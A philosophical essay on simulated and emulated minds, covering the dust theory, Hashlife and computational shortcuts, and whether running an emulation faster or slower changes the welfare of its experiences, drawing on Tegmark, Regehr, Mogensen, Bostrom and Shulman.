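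One way to resist this is to give orderly worlds more weight. In *The Mathematical Universe*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2007) considers doing so for his own theory that every mathematical structure physically exists. A world that takes n bits to describe would have a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so adding 100 bits to the description would divide its weight by about 10³⁰. This would favour worlds with simple laws. But Tegmark admits that the weights depend on how we encode the descriptions, and no encoding is obviously the right one. The dust theory's defenders would need to find the right encoding without limiting which readings of the dust are allowed.

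### Hashlife and the jump to the end

Removing states is another way to reach the bottom of the table. Regehr's *Does a Simulation Really Need to Be Run?* begins with ordinary shortcuts, such as not applying the rules to an empty region where nothing will happen. The Hashlife algorithm takes much bigger shortcuts.

In the Game of Life, influence spreads by at most one square per step. A block 1,024 squares wide therefore determines the state of its central region, 512 squares wide, 256 steps later, because nothing outside the block can affect that region in that time. Hashlife computes that state once and stores it. When the same block appears again, the program looks up the result and jumps ahead 256 steps. Regehr explains that Hashlife starts slowly and then speeds up enormously as its table of stored results fills. Different parts of the grid can also be at different times, and two squares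 n apart can differ by up to n steps.

Regehr thinks that conscious inhabitants could not feel the jumps, because the rules of their universe have not changed. They certainly could not notice the jumps, since the state after each one contains all the usual memories. But the proof about closed runs compares states that occur in both runs, and the run with jumps skips some states. The inhabitants' memories do not show that they experienced the skipped steps. As Regehr tells a reader, we could not rule out that the universe began 15 minutes ago with all our memories in place.

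Hashlife would probably save more work on the woman's kitchen wall than on her brain, because it relies on recurring patterns. Egan doubts that it could efficiently skip steps in a simulated human body. If it did skip some of her steps, it would often do so because it had already computed the same pattern. It would then be unclear whether she has an experience twice if the program computes it once and looks it up the next time.

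Regehr extends the idea to a simulated universe that is certain to run down to a known final state. A program could jump straight from the starting state to the final one, and everybody's life would fall within that jump. Regehr says this differs from Hashlife only in degree, and wonders whether we need to run simulations at all or only to set up their starting conditions.

Differences of degree can matter. Skipping one millisecond leaves out a five-hundredth of a half-second experience, while skipping to the end of the run leaves out everyone's experiences. Someone who thinks speed makes no difference doesn't have to say how long a skip must be before it matters. They can hold that a run contains only the experiences whose states it computes, and leave open whether very small gaps matter. On this view, a faster run contains all the same experiences because it computes all the same states.

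Tegmark reaches the same conclusion, starting from speed. He says that how fast time seems to pass for a simulated observer does not depend on how fast the computer runs. He adds that physicists can treat the universe as a four-dimensional whole that includes time, and concludes that the computer need only store the whole history. That history might fit on a memory stick, and he finds it absurd that the stick's existence could affect whether the world it describes is real.

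Tegmark's remark about speed does not support his conclusion about storage. In a four-dimensional universe, striking a match still causes a flame, but one entry on a memory stick need not cause another. He has a separate reason for the conclusion, which is his theory that mathematical structures exist whether or not anyone computes them. Someone who rejects that theory can still accept what he says about speed.

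Regehr prefers Tegmark's theory partly because he finds the other solutions he considers unconvincing, and partly because it removes the puzzle of why our universe's equations are special. On this theory, a simulation only lets us observe a world that exists anyway. One reader objected that this doesn't settle whether a particular simulation is conscious. If someone punches you and asks whether it hurt, saying that the multiverse contains every possible painful punch doesn't answer the question.

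### Where a defender can stop

One option is to require that a mind's states cause one another and also occur in order in time. This excludes Pruss's tower, dust and programs that nobody runs. Speed still makes no difference, because changing it preserves both the causes and the order. Pruss calls the requirement about time ad hoc. That requirement also implies that the coffee break contains the full experience however short it gets, but none if it takes no time. This is less strange than it sounds, since a line also remains a line however much we shorten it, until its length reaches zero.

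Any computer we could build would meet the requirement, because real signals take time to travel. But a defender of the requirement should explain why order in time matters if duration does not. Phillips's view that experience itself has the order it presents would explain this. Lee's view that the brain represents the order of events would not, because the brain could represent one thing as following another without the representation itself being spread over time.

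Requiring only causal links avoids this problem. It allows pauses and the tower, excludes dust and unrun programs, and preserves speed invariance. But Pruss gives an example in which causal links do not seem to determine the order of experiences. A conscious computer called Alice thinks about calculus for four days, and then her operator saves a backup. She spends day five on the foundations of mathematics and day six on group theory. The operator then restores the backup, so Alice thinks about foundations again on day seven. Day six contributes nothing to the computation on day seven. Yet if day five was miserable, Pruss thinks Alice should spend day six dreading day seven.

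A defender could answer that days five and seven are two continuations of day four, and that neither comes after day six in Alice's inner time. This answer makes her dread hard to justify, which some people will find unacceptable. But the disagreement is about the order of the days, and would be the same if all seven took half as long.

Causal links also seem too easy to find to be enough for consciousness. Shiller imagines a publisher that issues an atlas of every neuron in a brain each year, working out each edition from a copy of the last. Each recorded state causes the next, but few people would call the collection conscious. Shiller also describes a machine that scans a frozen brain and builds another from new atoms, frozen in the next state. He doubts that the resulting series of brains would have a mind.

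We could exclude these cases by requiring the parts of a mind to persist and to act on one another directly. But an ordinary computer might then fail the test too, because its data do nothing until the processor changes them, and they may move elsewhere in memory while the program runs. Shiller is unsure how much such details matter. They could be a serious problem for digital minds, but they don't undermine speed invariance, because none of the constraints he proposes specifies a number of seconds. A system that satisfies them at one speed should satisfy them at another.

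Regehr's discussion of a technique called Time Warp shows another consequence of the causal view. To save time, each processor runs ahead of its neighbours, and if a late message reveals a mistake, it restarts from an earlier state. Suppose the woman burns her hand on the stove, and then a message arrives showing that the stove was off. The program goes back, and she finishes her coffee with no memory of the burn. The discarded states did occur and cause one another, so on the causal view she felt the pain. This seems right, since a pain still hurts at the time even if it is later forgotten, but it means that a simulation could contain suffering that is missing from its final history.

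The remaining option is to accept the argument all the way through. Speed invariance would then be true but unimportant, because the woman's experience would be the same even with the computer switched off. Moravec accepts the moral implications. He thinks the suffering in a simulation exists whether or not anyone runs it, so people who run simulations of agony are not necessarily more wicked than authors who write about unhappy characters. For him, cruelty to simulated people matters because of its effects on our own world, including the risk that tortured minds might escape into it. Anyone who thinks that switching off a simulation of torture would spare somebody pain has to reject the argument at an earlier point.

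## Does running a life faster or slower change its welfare?

Most people who worry about suffering in simulations think a program has to be run before anyone suffers, but they can disagree about whether the speed of the run affects how much harm it does. Suppose engineers put an emulation through an hour of constant toothache at 1,000 times human speed, so the computer finishes in 3.6 seconds. If pain counts by how long it feels, and this hour feels as long as any other, the run is as bad for her as an hour of toothache is for a human patient. If pain counts by the clock, the run is only as bad as 3.6 seconds of toothache.

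Many writers on digital minds choose the hour, often without much argument. Mogensen thinks that they are too confident.

### Simone and her copies

Mogensen imagines a woman named Simone. Tiny probes record her neural activity throughout her life, and after she dies, people use the recordings to simulate it. He assumes for the sake of argument that what a mind is made of makes no difference to consciousness, so each simulation creates a new person who has all of Simone's experiences. Some simulations take decades and others less than an hour. If Simone lived to 80, a one-hour simulation would run about 700,000 times as fast as her life.

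He uses the term "phenomenal component" for the part of a person's lifetime welfare that depends on her conscious states. Hedonists, who think only pleasure and pain matter, would say this component is all of her welfare.

The argument for felt duration then rests on two claims. The first is that the phenomenal component is the same for Simone and every copy, since each life feels just like the others from the inside. The second is that the best explanation of this equality is that pleasures and pains count according to their felt duration, which is supposed to be the same in every run. Clock time differs hugely between the runs, so it could not be the right measure if the totals are equal.

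Mogensen grants that if the lives did go equally well, felt duration would plausibly explain why, but he denies that we should believe they do.

### Who relies on felt duration

Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a "principle of subjective rate of time", which holds that when the duration of an experience has basic moral significance, its subjective duration is what counts. They ask what should happen if a court sentences an upload to four years in prison. If the upload runs 1,000 times faster than a human brain, four calendar years would last 4,000 subjective years, and a sentence of four subjective years would end in about 35 hours.

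Bostrom and Yudkowsky distinguish subjective duration from the prisoner's own estimate of the time. A stimulant might make a person's thoughts race, so that more time seems to have passed, while the basic operations of the brain continue at their usual speed. Bostrom and Yudkowsky state the principle without arguing for it. *The Subject in Subjective Time*, the thesis that defends subjective time, criticizes most writers on the subject for doing the same.

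Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, use the principle to argue that speed is one way a digital mind could become a "super-beneficiary", a being that can turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans can. If a digital mind fits thousands of subjective years into a calendar year, they say, subjective time is the correct measure of how much it gains from living longer. A digital mind with enough money for hardware could perhaps buy a thousand extra subjective years within one calendar year, which even a rich human cannot do.

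They think speed is especially important to people who believe that we should benefit those who already exist and that creating new happy people benefits nobody. On this view, copying a happy mind would do little good, but speeding up an existing mind would give that individual more life.

The same two writers are more explicit about quantity in a later paper. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, propose that the same computation done in half the time produces experience of the same quantity and quality. They calculate subjective duration by multiplying clock time by the speed of computation. For the toothache, that gives

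3.6 seconds × 1,000 = 3,600 seconds, or one hour

They also propose that running a program twice produces twice as much experience as running it once. Two fast runs of the toothache would therefore contain two hours of pain, although both could be over in 7.2 seconds. They offer all these propositions very tentatively.

Lee gives the clearest example of why felt duration seems to matter to ordinary people as well. He thinks most people would choose an hour of pain at normal speed over an equally intense hour with the brain running twice as fast. That preference would conflict with a measure that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues proposed, which adds up the intensity of an experience at each moment over clock time. By that measure, the two hours are equally bad.

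Lee thinks that people would still prefer the pain that feels shorter even if it took longer by the clock, though they might also mind losing the extra time. He considers evidence that people neglect duration altogether. When they look back on a painful session, their ratings depend mostly on its worst moment and its end, and they may even prefer a session with some milder pain added. Lee replies that, on reflection, most people would accept that adding pain to the end of a session cannot improve it.

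However, Lee denies that experiences have a felt length of their own. The common preference may therefore have no basis, and he says that arguably we should revise it. His example shows how natural it is to count felt duration, but he does not defend doing so.

### Equal experience without equal welfare

Mogensen considers two reasons to think that Simone's copies have equally good lives. The first is that the copies cannot tell their lives apart, and the second is that the same computation produces each life. He rejects the first because a constant pain seems worse if it lasts two seconds instead of one, and the second because a model can leave out time even when time matters.

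If he is right, someone can believe that Simone's experiences have exactly the same character in every run and still deny that the runs are equally good for her. We can check that this position is consistent by writing down both ways of adding up a pain. Let e(n) be the intensity of the pain at step n, h the simulated time per step, and k the speed factor. The totals are

by felt duration: the sum of e(n) × h over all the steps

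by clock time: the sum of e(n) × h/k over all the steps

The experience is the same in every run, so the intensities are too. The totals by clock time still differ, because each step is weighted by how long it takes on the clock, and that changes with the running speed. The table gives the length of human toothache that would be as bad as the emulation's, assuming that felt duration matches simulated time.

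| Speed factor | Clock time | If felt duration counts | If objective duration counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.6 seconds | 1 hour | 3.6 seconds |
| 1 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 1/17 | 17 hours | 1 hour | 17 hours |

Mogensen's definition of the phenomenal component doesn't settle whether running speed can change it. A critic might argue that if the component depends only on conscious states, the same states must give the same component. But almost everyone thinks that the length of time a person spends in a conscious state also matters. Otherwise a steady headache would be no worse for lasting all day. The definition is compatible with measuring that length by the clock or in some other way.

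The disagreement would affect what people ought to choose. Suppose the emulation must have either 60 felt minutes of toothache at a speed factor of 1 or 65 felt minutes at a factor of 1,000. Someone who counts felt duration will advise her to take the 60 minutes, while someone who counts clock time will advise her to take the 65, since they last 3.9 seconds of clock time.

*The Value of Time* asks whether it would be unreasonable to choose a second of torture that seems like an hour over an hour of torture, just to get it over with sooner. The author suspects that the answer depends on what we think time is. If time really moves from past to future, it might make sense to want to get past the pain quickly. If past and future events are as real as present ones, just as distant places are as real as nearby ones, then getting past the pain does not make it any less real.

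The wish to get suffering over with is hard to apply to a closed run, though. A victim halfway through torture has the same number of thoughts and cries ahead of her at either speed. The fast run ends sooner for someone outside it. Knowing this beforehand could give her some comfort, but she would get the same comfort if the engineers had lied to her about the speed.

### What Mogensen does not claim

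In the introduction to a 2023 version of the paper, Mogensen says that he offers no positive argument for measuring experiences by clock time (the right-hand column of the table), but thinks doing so is more plausible than it first appears. He also gives some credence to the view that neither felt nor objective duration matters fundamentally, and that longer pains are worse for some reason that has nothing essentially to do with time.

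A reader of that version objected that two brains going through the same physical events at different speeds should have experiences of equal value. Mogensen replied that he had tried to show only that one argument for this equality is bad, so anyone who believes in the equality needs a different reason. When the reader asked what a timeless model of consciousness fails to explain, he answered that it fails to explain only the fact that experience unfolds in time. He agreed that we might doubt whether clock time matters ethically.

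This makes his position harder to refute than a defence of clock time would be. Measuring by the clock has consequences that many people would reject. Engineers torturing an emulation could remove 99.9% of the badness by running her a thousand times faster, although she would still go through every moment of terror. If they slowed a happy emulation to one step per century, each year of clock time would do her as much good as a year at normal speed, although she would not complete a single thought in it.

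Measuring welfare by clock time would also change which digital minds count as super-beneficiaries. Running one blissful mind for an hour at 1,000 times normal speed takes roughly as much computation as running 1,000 copies of it for an hour at normal speed. Both contain 1,000 hours of bliss if felt duration counts, but by clock time the fast mind has only one. People who count clock time should therefore prefer many slow minds to a few fast ones, at least until so many minds need too much memory. Digital minds might still have enormous claims on our resources for reasons other than speed. Shulman and Bostrom list several, including rapid copying, a low cost of living and pleasures that never become boring.

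Mogensen can accept that all this counts against clock time without giving up his main point. But his critics may wonder whether they need an argument that the runs are equally good. Perhaps they find it obvious, as Mogensen finds it obvious that two seconds of constant pain are worse than one. His best answer is that we have all felt longer and shorter pains, while nobody has lived through the same hour at two speeds.

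### Does felt duration matter in itself?

Mogensen also argues that we understand felt duration too poorly to trust a bare intuition that it matters. He cites the psychologist John Wearden and colleagues, who found that people often say time went fast when they mean only that it was later than they thought. Someone who looks up from a novel and sees that it is midnight may say the evening flew by, without having felt time pass quickly while reading.

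One advantage of counting felt duration is that it could explain an apparent asymmetry between suffering and happiness. Some philosophers think that an hour of intense suffering is worse than an hour of equally intense happiness is good. Studies find that time seems to pass slowly when people feel bad and quickly when they feel good. If an hour of misery feels like 70 minutes and an hour of joy feels like 50, we should expect the hour of misery to count for more.

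Mogensen then takes the two theories of felt duration he finds most plausible and asks whether either describes something worth caring about. On the theory of Arstila and Phillips, time feels slow when our thoughts speed up relative to the events we perceive. Mogensen thinks that a pain is no worse merely because the sufferer's thoughts and memories are moving faster. Faster thoughts might make the pain worse indirectly, for example if a dental patient used the extra thoughts to imagine everything that could go wrong with the tooth. But he would count that as a change in the pain's intensity, and he wants to know whether felt duration matters when intensity stays the same.

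One could object that describing what underlies an experience often makes it sound unimportant, even when it matters. Toothache is bad, even though a list of the nerve cells that fire during one doesn't sound terrible. Mogensen replies that we know pain by feeling it and can tell directly that it matters, however a neurologist describes it. Arstila and Phillips's theory, by contrast, already describes felt duration in terms of experiences we know by having them. If felt duration still sounds unimportant when described that way, perhaps it is.

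The other is Merino-Rajme's theory that experience comes in frames. Mogensen looks for a reason why a pain divided into more frames would be worse. His more promising suggestion relies on the view that the badness of pain rises faster than its intensity. Suppose, for example, that badness is the square of intensity, and a throbbing pain alternates rapidly between intensities of 2 and 8. A mind with short frames feels both levels, and the average badness is (4 + 64)/2 = 34. If a mind with long frames blurs them into a steady 5, the badness is 25.

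But nobody knows whether minds average pain like this, and the explanation gives no reason to think that more frames would worsen a pain of constant intensity. It also implies no difference between Simone's copies, because speeding up the whole simulation speeds up the throbbing and the frames together. Mogensen alternatively suggests that more frames might leave shorter gaps between bursts of pain, but this depends on measuring pain by the clock.

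Mogensen concludes that felt duration does not matter in itself under either theory. He admits he has no proof that a better theory is impossible, and says he is shifting the burden of proof to those who think felt duration is what counts.

Mogensen's strongest example may not apply to sped-up emulations, however. He asks whether faster thoughts make a pain worse, but he speeds up only the thoughts and keeps the pain the same. Speeding up an emulation also speeds up whatever produces the pain. Someone could agree that racing thoughts don't make a toothache worse and still believe that a brain that goes through an hour's worth of toothache in 3.6 seconds contains an hour's worth of pain. They would be measuring pain by how much of the painful process takes place, which doesn't require duration to have a special feel. Mogensen could fairly ask why pain should be measured this way, but his objections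 to the two theories of felt duration don't settle whether it should.

### A life in an arcade

*The Subject in Subjective Time* tries to give the missing reason. It starts with a scene based on the cartoon *Rick and Morty*, in which you take off a headset in an arcade and remember that your whole life so far, with everyone you loved in it, was a game that lasted a few minutes. The thesis compares this with two other games. One is an ordinary game that also lasts a few minutes. The other begins by giving the player false memories of a whole life, so only the last few minutes of that life actually take place.

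All three games contain a few minutes of experience by the clock. Afterwards, the player who lived a whole life and the one with false memories believe the same things about what happened. Yet the lived life seems to matter far more than either of the other games. The paper acknowledges that it is hard to say why. Examining the player's feelings moment by moment does not reveal the difference, and judging by later memories would count the false ones too.

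The proposed solution distinguishes two ways of thinking about welfare. On the "container view", what matters is how much well-being the universe contains, and people are like the buckets that hold it. On the "subject view", well-being matters because it is good for someone, so we should ask how much of it happens to that person. The thesis suggests measuring the person by the progress of the stream of thought that has the experiences. If E(t) is how good or bad the experience is at clock time t, and T′(t) is the rate at which that stream advances, the two totals are

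container view: ∫ E(t) dt

subject view: ∫ E(t) T′(t) dt

For a toothache of intensity 1 that lasts 3.6 seconds at a speed factor of 1,000, T′ is 1,000 throughout. The first integral is 3.6. The second is 3,600, the same as for an hour of that toothache at normal speed.

The thesis also has an answer to Mogensen's point about racing thoughts. When we imagine thinking faster, we tend to picture a few busy thoughts rather than a change in the thoughts that make up the person. Our lack of concern about those few thoughts may therefore be weak evidence about a change to the whole mind.

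When the author put the proposal to him, Mogensen replied that we might be our feelings rather than our thoughts. In that case, we could not use the speed of thought to judge how much of a person there is to feel the pain. The author finds this hard to dismiss, since a thinking machine with no feelings seems hollow, while a creature with feelings but no thoughts might still matter.

The thesis responds by questioning how we measure feelings. Suppose a brain processes a certain amount of a hormone. If everything in the brain slows down, the processing takes longer, but the amount of hormone is the same. Adding up how much hormone was being processed at each moment would give a larger figure, but nobody would call that the amount of hormone. The author thinks measuring experience by clock time is odd in the same way.

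Yet we do measure some things that way. A hotel charges a guest twice as much for two nights as for one, although only one guest has stayed. The comparison with hormones assumes, without showing, that pain is more like the hormone than the hotel room. The author also acknowledges a difficulty for the subject view, which seems to imply that if nothing changes in a mental state, it doesn't matter how long the state lasts.

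Another defence of subjective time, which the thesis traces to Jason Schukraft's work on animal welfare, is that we already measure suffering subjectively. We care how much an electric shock hurts, not what its voltage is, so perhaps we should treat duration the same way. Mogensen answers that we should compare the shock with the pain it causes. If a burn hurts for an hour after a second's contact with a stove, we should count the hour and ignore the second. But we can measure that hour with a clock, so the comparison shows that we should time the experience instead of its cause, not which kind of time we should use.

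### Goods that are not feelings

Speed could affect the rest of a person's welfare differently. *The Subject in Subjective Time* points out that achievements come in whole numbers, so a life contains the same number of them however fast it runs. A long love affair is less straightforward, because its value may lie partly in its length and partly in what the couple did together.

How fully a person's preferences are satisfied may have little to do with felt duration. The reader who proposed the two brains to Mogensen also imagined two people who live nearly identical lives over the same period, one with twice the subjective rate of experience. Each wants to get married, have children and see less suffering in the world. If welfare is getting what one wants, the faster person does not seem to gain twice as much from getting married.

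Some preferences are about objective time. A reader of the thesis cares about it because missing some of it would mean missing chances to change the world. An emulation running at 1/17 of normal speed would live through little more than a year while her daughter outside grew from a newborn to an adult. In a closed run she would not know that she had missed her daughter's childhood, but if she wanted to be there for it, the slow run would have gone worse for her than a run at normal speed with the same experiences.
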